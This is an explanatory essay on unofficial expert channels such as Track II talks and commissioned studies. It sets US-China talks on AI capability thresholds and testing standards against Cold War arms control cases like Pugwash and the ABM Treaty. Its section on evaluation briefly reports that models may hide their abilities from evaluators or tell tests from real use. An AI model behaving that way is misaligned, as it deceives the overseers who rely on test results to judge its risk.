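# Unofficial expert channels between governments and AI developers on capability thresholds and evaluation standards

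## What unofficial expert channels are, and what an AI agreement would ask of them

An unofficial expert channel is any route by which people without authority to commit a government supply ideas, facts or draft terms to people who have it. Scientists who meet privately with colleagues from a rival country form one, as does a research institute that writes a study for a ministry. During and after the Cold War, these channels helped governments reach agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They were most useful when the experts worked out what a proposed limit meant and how to measure it. Chinese and Western experts now hold similar talks about advanced AI.

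Governments have a new reason to want the help. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a US-China dialogue on AI. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed discussing the harder topic of what a developer must do before it releases a system.

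The American and Chinese governments share no definition of a dangerous capability and no common test for one. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, described the tests in both countries as nascent and largely without common standards. The name of the subject also differs. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". That difference is probably harmless, but if the governments disagreed about what makes a model dangerous, they could agree to the same wording and then hold their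 companies to quite different standards.

The people in charge of the US-China AI dialogue aren't specialists either, so the technical substance has to come from somebody else. The dialogue runs under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, and Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

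### Tracks, studies and communities

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part, and Track I talks are between officials who speak for their governments. The first US-China talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, were Track I, and they went badly. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Four attendees gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Both accounts appeared in American publications, and a Chinese delegate might describe the talks differently. Still, it seems clear that the two delegations had not agreed beforehand on what to discuss.

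Track II talks are between private individuals only. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) explains that participants may have close contacts in government, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several such discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people can speak more candidly in these talks, partly because they feel no need to reach a public consensus.

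In Track 1.5 talks, private experts meet with officials who attend in a personal capacity. From 2009, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state institute in Beijing, held talks on cybersecurity in this format. In practice, Track 1.5 and Track II are hard to tell apart. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones. They describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a quasi-government organisation that is funded by the central and municipal governments and was also among the leading developers of frontier models in 2023. When a Chinese participant suggests an idea, American participants therefore have to guess whether anyone in Beijing has already approved it.

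In a commissioned study, a government, foundation or international body pays outsiders to analyze a question it has set, and rivals don't have to meet. The British government, for instance, commissioned the International AI Safety Report after its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that wrote it. A study produces a text that critics can examine line by line, which private talks rarely do.

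The term "epistemic community" refers to the experts themselves, whatever format they work in. The political scientist Peter Haas gave it its standard definition in 1992, as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy-makers need. In his account, the members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about causes, tests for whether a claim is sound, and a policy project. Economists as a profession would not qualify, because they share methods but want different policies. Nor would a trade lobby, because its members can share an interest without agreeing on the evidence. One of Haas's cases was the network of atmospheric scientists who linked chlorofluorocarbons to ozone loss and pressed governments to restrict the chemicals. Haas argued that such communities gain influence when ministers are uncertain how a problem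 works or where their own country's interest in it lies. Ministers then turn to people who seem to know, and the advice shapes what they take that interest to be.

Guest and colleagues think that communities like this helped nuclear arms control and hope that talks on AI safety can have a similar effect. AI probably does not have such a community yet. Many Chinese and Western researchers worry about AI safety, and some agree on how harm could come about. The most obvious thing they lack is an agreed way to judge whether a claim about a model is sound.

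### Five jobs

It helps to separate the jobs that an unofficial channel can do, because they call for different people.

1. Experts can supply concepts. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers draw up glossaries of key terms, partly to lower the language barrier and partly because writing one together may itself be a basis for cooperation.
2. They can carry messages. Beijing cut off direct military talks with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, at the time the top China official on the US National Security Council, told KPBS that the American side floated ideas in Track II about the level and topics of renewed talks, then took them back into formal channels and negotiated. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023.
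3. They can settle technical facts. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. That is one man's remark about one set of tests, but agreement between laboratories that do not trust each other is the right kind of evidence.
4. They can draft terms. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, yet no written statement from the talks includes the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Somebody would still have to write down which decisions the leaders meant and what taking part amounts to. Private experts can try out wordings that officials remain free to disown.
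5. They can try out verification before any treaty requires it. American seismologists did so in 1986, when they set up instruments in Soviet Kazakhstan under a private agreement. For AI, a modest equivalent would be for one laboratory in each country to run the same test on the same openly available model and see whether the scores match.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that only years of quiet Track II dialogue had made this agreement possible. His claim deserves some caution because he is judging work he took part in. The agreement was also easier to reach than a shared standard for testing models would be. The two leaders needed a shared idea and acceptable words for it, but nobody had to measure anything,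 and they set up no way to check compliance. A testing standard would need all five jobs, and governments would still have to want the result. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a CSIS dialogue with China, said that Track II can gain time and prepare the ground but does not make up for a lack of leadership.

### A model that might help a novice

Suppose the two governments want companies to take precautions with any model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. This is a first attempt at a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability in a model at which agreed safeguards or restrictions begin to apply. (A red line, by contrast, is an outright prohibition on a behaviour or use.) Nobody could apply this threshold as worded, because its terms are too vague. The novice might be a school-leaver or a biology graduate who has never handled a virus. "Help" needs a baseline, since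 textbooks and search engines also help. "Make" could cover the whole process or one difficult step.

These choices can change whether a model is judged to cross a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a process has five independent steps, and that a novice completes each one with probability 0.6 using only the internet and 0.8 using the model as well. The model raises the success rate on each step by a third, but it raises the chance of finishing all five roughly fourfold, from about 8% (0.6⁵) to about 33% (0.8⁵). If the agreement sets the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, a government that measures single steps will find the model below the threshold, while one that measures the whole process will find it well above.

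An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The cheapest kind here is a written exam, in which testers give the model laboratory problems and score its answers. Testers can repeat it quickly, but a model may answer correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. A controlled trial comes closer to measuring how much the model helps such people. Researchers give one group of novices the model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a stronger model may appear before the results do. Even a good result becomes outdated because, as Singer points out, models change after release as developers update them and users discover new capabilities.

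Elicitation is the work testers do with prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who simply asks may get refusals and record a score near zero. Another tester who trains the refusals away, connects the model to search tools and allows fifty attempts per question may get a high score from the same model. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or too little elicitation, and it might also reflect a model that hides its ability. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document, lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

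Rivals also find it difficult to be open with each other about elicitation. Singer wants the two sides to discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He doesn't want them to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or to share specialist knowledge in areas such as biology that could add to the danger. His caution is reasonable, but a model's score on a pathogen test depends heavily on those details, so two laboratories that keep them secret will struggle to tell whether their scores are comparable.

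Verification means collecting evidence to judge whether another party is keeping an agreement. If a company in California reports that its model stayed below the threshold, officials in Beijing will want to know whether it tested the version it released, and how thoroughly. The company holds most of that evidence. After the September summit, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported, so any evidence the two countries share will probably have to stop well short of access to the models themselves.

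### Who has to agree

The governments that signed nuclear arms control treaties owned the weapons and controlled the laboratories that designed them, so they could order their own compliance. With AI, companies hold most of the leading models, much of the knowledge of how to build them and most of the skill in testing them. Singer calls the developers the world's foremost experts on their own products and wants the US government to work closely with them in any talks. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Some of the people best able to give a government a second opinion on a model may work for its developer's competitor.

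So developers would be parties to a working agreement as well as its subjects. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, laid out two steps for the planned US-China incident channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first need a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Test results would seem to need the same two steps, and the countries' domestic rules already differ. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao explains, and some services need a security assessment before launch, but no current rule lets an independent evaluator work inside a company on a continuing basis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that evaluators do so, with access during training, but US regulation does not require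 it.

The companies have expertise, but they also have a stake in the outcome. A developer that helps define which capabilities are dangerous has reason to prefer a definition that excludes its own models, or a test that smaller rivals cannot afford. Foreign governments know this. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow frontier development, the idea was poorly received in China, KPBS reported. Companies may also stay away from talks themselves. Guest and colleagues warn that institutions may not let their people attend safety talks if they fear that technical know-how will leak to competitors. Outside experts cannot bind anyone and own no frontier models, which is a weakness, but it also means that officials and developers can hear them out without conceding anything.

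The organisations involved fall mostly into four groups. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Several publish safety frameworks, which set out their own thresholds and responses. State AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for governments. Third-party evaluators, such as the Californian non-profit METR, belong to neither a developer nor a government. Convenors, which include Carnegie, CSIS and the National Committee on US-China Relations, choose the participants and run the meetings. Shanghai AI Lab doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups because it has state backing, builds its own models and also tests models for extreme risks.

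## Studies commissioned from outside government

A government that has no experts of its own on a question, or doesn't trust the ones it has, can commission a study from outsiders. The result depends on who sets the question, who pays, which secrets the authors may see, who reviews the draft, and whether the government wants options, numbers or draft terms. The US National Academy of Sciences went through this process in the early 1990s, when it studied what to do with plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons.

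### A standard for surplus plutonium

In March 1992 the National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee met a counterpart group from the Russian Academy of Sciences. It then briefed Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, on the talks, and he asked for a full-scale study of the options, according to the study's preface, which CCNR's *"Burning" Weapons Plutonium* reprints. Scowcroft formally set the question, but the experts had probably raised it with him first. The Department of Energy's nuclear energy office paid for the study. Some of the committee's members, including the physicist Richard Garwin, had long experience of classified weapons work, but they wrote for publication, and experts from outside the committee reviewed the draft.

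The academy released *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* on 24 January 1994. The committee recommended that the United States and Russia declare their total stocks of weapons and fissile material and allow monitoring of warhead dismantling. According to the academy's summary in *U.S.-German Cooperation in the Elimination of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1995), the two countries should then place the material in internationally monitored storage and withdraw it only for non-weapons purposes.

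The committee also proposed a test for when plutonium would count as disposed of, called the "spent fuel standard". Weapons plutonium meets the standard when it is about as hard to steal and extract as the plutonium in used fuel from civilian reactors, where intense radiation protects it. Garwin, who expected more than 50 tons to become surplus in each country by 2003, explained that plutonium meeting the standard is no more dangerous per kilogram than the much larger civilian stock. Negotiators didn't have to agree on an absolute level of safety, because they could compare the surplus with material that both countries already had to guard.

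In 2000 the two governments agreed to each dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, when almost none of it had been disposed of. The study had given the governments a usable definition, but disposal was still expensive and relations between the two countries got worse.

### Neff's uranium proposal

Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed without a commission that the United States buy the uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and use it as reactor fuel. He published the proposal in the New York Times in October 1991. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in 1993 that covered 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, roughly the content of 20,000 warheads, and the last shipment of fuel reached the United States in 2013. For much of that time, the fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity.

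Neff had chosen the easier material, so his example does not show that unpaid proposals work better than commissioned studies. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactors need less than 5%. Engineers can mix one tonne of weapons uranium with weaker uranium to make roughly thirty tonnes of fuel, which nobody can use in a bomb without enriching it again. They cannot dilute plutonium like this, as the National Academy of Sciences explained, and plutonium fuel costs more than ordinary fuel even if the plutonium is free. Russia could therefore earn money by disposing of its uranium, but somebody would have to pay to dispose of the plutonium.

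Neff may not deserve all the credit either. In AC4's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, the interviewer says the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped some of the early ideas for the deal surface.

### The Harvard study and the Nunn-Lugar programme

In 1991 Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, led a study of what would happen to some 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. No government had asked for the study, and the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, was a main funder. In *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, Carter's team recommended that Washington pay to keep the weapons secure. Carter later recalled, "We had the study but not yet the audience" (quoted in Soskis 2013, *Nunn-Lugar Report*).

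On 19 November 1991 the foundation's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with their aides, and two days later he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. Before the end of the month, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend money on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) puts the number of Soviet warheads outside Russia that year at 3,429. By 2009, according to Soskis, the programme had been responsible for dismantling or eliminating 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

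Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had withdrawn a similar proposal only six days before Carter's briefing, and several senators who had opposed it voted for the new bill. The study was one of several changes that could explain the shift. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan, and a Soviet deputy minister and two analysts from Moscow came to Washington to describe the danger themselves. The new bill also concentrated on weapons, while the earlier proposal would have funded humanitarian aid and housing for retired officers as well, which opponents could attack as foreign aid.

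Soskis thinks Nunn, who had worried about the arsenal for months, might have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems right, and speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved in December. A former Harvard staff member said that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch a particular programme, and that Nunn's interest sharpened the team's focus. Many of these accounts come from participants or from foundations that funded the work, so they may well overrate the experts' role.

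### The summer of 1960

Some studies matter mainly because of who works on them. In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought physicists, lawyers and strategists together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss arms control. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists Hans Bethe, Jerome Wiesner and Thomas Schelling among them. The discussions led to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling and Halperin wrote at Harvard with support from foundations. They tried out chapters on a Harvard-MIT seminar whose members included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow and Abram Chayes, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the "Golden Age" of Arms Control*. Within months Bundy was John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, and Rostow and Chayes also had posts in the administration.

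Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Reducing the number of weapons was one way to do this, but a reduction could also fail to make war less likely. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles on open launch pads. In a crisis, each has a reason to fire first, because it could lose its missiles if it waits. If both cut to 50, they still have that reason. If both instead put their 100 missiles in submarines that the other cannot find, neither gains much by firing first, even though neither has given up any missiles.

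No government commissioned the book, but government work had suggested its subject. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, attributed much of the new thinking to the attention governments were paying to surprise attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) recounts that the Eisenhower administration's talks on surprise attack and nuclear testing came to nothing at the time. The outsiders kept working on surprise attack after the diplomats got stuck. Their effect on how people thought is much harder to measure than the number of missiles dismantled.

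### Funding, secrecy and the choice of question

Outside experts can reach wrong conclusions even when they have access to secret information. In 1957 the Eisenhower administration asked a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither, of the Ford Foundation, to assess a proposal for fallout shelters across the country. The panel widened its study to all of American nuclear defence. In November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it warned in a top-secret report that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended spending tens of billions of dollars on missiles and shelters. Its conclusions leaked to the press and strengthened the belief in a "missile gap", which Kennedy used in his 1960 campaign. In 1961 satellite photographs indicated that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire.

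The panel had seen secret intelligence, but the intelligence on Soviet missiles was largely guesswork, and secrecy kept most outsiders from checking the panel's interpretation. The plutonium study was easier to challenge. DeVolpi published his objections within six months in *The Physics and Policy of Plutonium Disposition* (1994), and the same issue of the newsletter carried a briefing by the committee's chairman, so readers could compare the two.

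Experts can do a good deal without access to secrets. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, Wiesner wrote that there was little literature on arms control because few people had done any work worth publishing, not because of secrecy. Military secrets, he said, constantly leaked into newspapers. Schelling and Halperin's way of thinking can be applied without classified figures. Outsiders do need such figures to estimate how many missiles a rival has built, and without them can only repeat someone else's guess.

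There is no clear sign in these cases that a funder dictated a conclusion. The Energy Department's nuclear office had an obvious interest in reactors, but the academy's committee recommended mixing plutonium into glass with radioactive waste as well as burning it in reactors. Funding has more influence over which experts are available when needed. The Carnegie Corporation had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, so in 1991 it could produce a team that already favoured cooperation with Moscow. Soskis couldn't establish whether the Harvard researchers would have managed without the money.

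The choice of authors can decide whether a rival will listen. Gerald Holton, who edited the Daedalus issue, picked contributors to represent American points of view, partly because any treaty would have to satisfy the US Senate. That is sensible, but the other side also has to accept the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of them discuss a case in which the other side refused. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and consultants, proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One group of researchers in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

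### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has authors and advisers from many countries. Governments asked for it at Bletchley Park as a shared base of evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio et al., 2026). The countries included China but not the United States.

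The nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. This leaves governments with much less control than they have over the UN climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. In return, the writers make no policy recommendations. This probably helps explain why so many governments take part, since a country can nominate an expert without worrying that the writers will tell it to pass a law.

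Unlike the plutonium committee, Bengio and colleagues are not free to recommend a standard, which limits what they can offer a negotiator. They report, for example, that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A negotiator would next want to know how much help to a novice is too much, but they cannot recommend a limit.

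### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, Singapore's government convened a narrower exercise, a two-day meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries on priorities for safety research. The lead writers circulated a draft to a steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds. Casper and Mindermann (2026) stress that the resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is not a policy document. Participants could rank research problems, but they left out policy research.

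The paper's greatest strength is probably its list of contributors. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part alongside people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. By contrast, no Chinese developer appears among the companies that reviewed the International AI Safety Report. A Chinese company that has to apply a testing standard is more likely to accept it if its own engineers helped work out what the tests can show.

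Casper and Mindermann write that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. If 1,000 attempts produce no dangerous answer, an attacker might still succeed on the next one with a better prompt. Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to record the version of the system, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. They also describe an arrangement in which outside evaluators cannot see a model's parameters and its developer cannot see the exact tests. Rivals could use a similar arrangement to protect both their technology and their test questions.

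Casper and Mindermann write that competing companies and governments might gain from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, but they leave the development of practical thresholds to further research. Scientists can estimate how much a model raises a novice's chances of making a pathogen, but setting a threshold also requires a political choice about how much risk a society should accept.

The two documents agree on a lot, but their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore document, Casper worked on both, and the Singapore draft drew on the Report. Neither had a participant from the US government, although officials from the British and Korean institutes and researchers from a Chinese state institute went to Singapore. American officials in the dialogue with China would therefore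 be using texts their government did not help write.

### California's study of thresholds

After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice that he could turn into law. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, described thresholds based on test results as promising but difficult to apply. For the time being, the group preferred thresholds based on the computing power used in training, ideally combined with other measures.

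The law Newsom signed in September 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Officials can check both figures without testing a model, but neither figure measures what a model can do. A small company could therefore train a dangerous model efficiently and escape most of the law.

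## Private talks between American and Soviet scientists

American and Soviet scientists talked privately through much of the Cold War to find out what limits the other side's experts would accept. A government can't learn this from a commissioned study, which shows only what limit its own experts favour.

The best-known of these talks are the Pugwash Conferences. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton invited 22 scientists from East and West to Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. He was responding to an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein (Pugwash, 1987). Rani found in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that until then, Soviet and American scientists had had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons together.

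The Dartmouth Conferences followed in 1960, when the magazine editor Norman Cousins brought American and Soviet citizens together at Dartmouth College. Writers and business leaders took part, and they discussed relations between the two countries in general. In 1964, scientists who knew each other through Pugwash started a smaller bilateral forum for more technical work, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty led the American side.

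### Three days in Moscow

The study group's meeting in Moscow on 28-30 December 1967 is unusually well documented. It took more than a year to arrange. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had hoped to invite the Americans in late 1966 but could not get permission, which he blamed on the fighting in Vietnam. According to an American intelligence report relayed in the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), approval finally came "from the top". Doty (1967) wrote to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, that he had heard Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had cleared the idea.

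Both sides sent people with access to their own governments. The American group included Jerome Wiesner, who had been John F. Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The Soviet group included Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the arms industry, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

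Three weeks before the meeting, the Americans prepared with officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and with Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author, who now worked at the Pentagon. Washington had already proposed official talks on missiles, but Moscow had not set a date. Nearly all of the study group thought they could help most by bringing the Soviet government to those talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Two days later, Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov an article and a list of questions so that the Soviet scientists could think about their answers.

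Everyone spoke as an individual. According to the minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty said that his group's views were close to the administration's and that he would point out where they differed. When Millionshchikov mentioned quantities, Wiesner reminded him that they were not negotiating. At the end, Millionshchikov asked that nothing reach the press and suggested that the Americans describe their trip to reporters as purely scientific. The minutes were confidential, but they named the speaker of almost every remark, so the participants' governments could find out who had said what.

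Millionshchikov also said he couldn't yet take the American questions to his leaders, because they would examine him like a student and he did not want to be caught without answers. So the group drew up a list of about a dozen questions to study before meeting again.

### The case against missile defences

The Americans had come to argue against anti-ballistic missiles, which are supposed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Suppose the Soviet Union has 200 missiles and the United States builds a defence against them. Soviet planners don't know how well it works, so they assume it could stop half and build another 200 to be safe. If it stops only a quarter, 300 of the 400 missiles would get through, and the United States would be in more danger than it was without the defence. George Rathjens, one of the Americans, said something like this was already happening, since his country was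 putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences.

Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each country has 400 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy half of the other side's. Without defences, the attacker must still expect 200 missiles in reply. If a country's defences could stop 200 missiles, it could protect its cities, but only by firing first.

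Wiesner thought a missile defence would be useful if both countries gave up their missiles, as insurance against a few that one of them had hidden. He thought it would be most unsettling if each kept a small force of one or two hundred missiles, because a defence might then stop nearly all of the other side's missiles.

The Soviet participants raised good objections. Anatoly Blagonravov, an engineer, said that designers would keep improving missiles whatever the other side did about defence, though he conceded that defences might affect how many missiles a country built. The Americans also thought that a "thin" defence against a small nuclear power such as China would do little harm. Shchukin replied that a defence too thin to disturb the balance would be a cobweb, useless against a missile attack.

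### Who persuaded whom

In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each only two small defended areas. Many scientists think their private talks made the treaty possible. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), American scientists proposed such a treaty to Soviet colleagues in 1964, and Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich later helped persuade the Soviet government to accept it.

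The political scientist Emanuel Adler made a version of this argument in 1992. In his account, a community of American experts developed the theory of arms control at home, the US government then adopted it as its basis for negotiating, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. This community is essentially the group that met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960. Adler gives less weight to private meetings than to the US government's decision to use the experts' work.

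Matthew Evangelista, also a political scientist, looked more closely at the Soviet side in his book *Unarmed Forces*, and Rani assesses his evidence. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, probably Millionshchikov, was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964. Two Americans who met him before and after further informal talks that year thought the talks had made him more sympathetic to it. Soviet Pugwash scientists also had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the officials who handled arms control. But Rani notes that there is very little direct evidence that they used those connections to argue against missile defences.

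Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers* reports that in the 1980s a group in the Soviet Academy wrote to American colleagues, crediting American physicists with key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists to oppose missile defences. The letter is valuable evidence because it came from the side that changed its mind. But its writers wanted to find out whether American scientists still opposed missile defences, so they had a reason to be generous about the Americans' past influence. They also dated the persuasion to the late 1960s, while von Hippel put the decisive conversations in 1964.

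Soviet scientists may have accepted the case against missile defences in 1964, but Kosygin had not by early 1967. In London that February, British ministers urged him to agree to a halt in missile defences. Kosygin said he fully understood the view that defences stimulate new offensive weapons, according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). But he rejected it, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. He thought a halt to defences would only free money for offensive missiles.

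Kosygin met Lyndon Johnson and McNamara in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 and told them that offensive weapons caused more tension than defensive ones. He was willing to discuss both together, according to Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, and the Americans replied several times that they wanted to discuss both. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still complained that they were interested only in defences and said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam war went on.

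In the Moscow minutes, the Soviet scientists congratulate the Americans on changing their minds. If the Americans had persuaded them, I would expect the minutes to show the Soviet scientists explaining why their own views had changed. Millionshchikov recalled that when Jack Ruina, an American engineer, called for a ban on defences in 1964, the Soviet side hadn't thought the idea worth analysing. He was pleased that the Americans would now discuss offence and defence together, and two of his colleagues said much the same. Doty regretted that the two groups had been unable to stay in close contact over the previous three years.

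None of this rules out Evangelista's account. Several officials were listening, and a Soviet scientist who privately agreed with the Americans might have found it safer to present his agreement as their concession. But it suggests that ideas moved in both directions. American scientists explained why defences could be dangerous, and Soviet scientists insisted, as Kosygin did, that limiting defences alone was unacceptable.

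Moscow agreed to official talks in mid-1968, and they opened in November 1969. The two governments took another year and a half to agree to focus on a permanent treaty on defences while also working out some limits on offensive weapons (Nazarkin, 2021). In May 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit defences. Kosygin said in London that he did not want to develop them because they were very costly. If his engineers had also concluded that the defences would not work, he would lose almost nothing by giving them up. Brezhnev wanted an arms control success. By 1969 the United States was also planning a larger defence programme of its own, which Moscow had reason to prevent.

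Rani thinks it about equally likely that all the Soviet technical advisers had given up on the technology and that some were still optimistic. If some were still optimistic, the scientists' warnings mattered a great deal; otherwise, the leaders would have agreed without the scientists. She still counts the treaty as a big win for unofficial diplomacy, which seems a little strong given her own odds.

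Historians who have worked through the archives are more reserved about Pugwash than the participants. Kubbig (1998) found that previously neglected sources show both its importance as a forum for communication and its limitations. Kraft (2018) introduces a collection of studies on Pugwash in six other countries, among them China, Japan and West Germany, and engagement differed from country to country. A history that follows only the Americans and the Soviets up to 1972 will probably make Pugwash look more like an arms control negotiation than it was.

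The private talks probably helped Soviet experts understand what worried the Americans, and so made the official talks easier. The evidence does not show that the treaty depended on the private talks.

### Deciding what to count

The Moscow meeting looks more impressive as an attempt to work out what a limit would mean. Wiesner thought the only practical approach was to count launchers, but he saw that a missile with one warhead would count the same as a missile with several, despite their different military effect. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles counted launchers and did not limit warheads, and both countries then added thousands of warheads.

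Doty suggested that each side might have the same small number of defensive missiles and radars. The ABM Treaty allowed each side the same number of interceptors. The group also asked whether to treat defending missile bases separately from defending cities. The treaty let each country defend its capital and one missile field.

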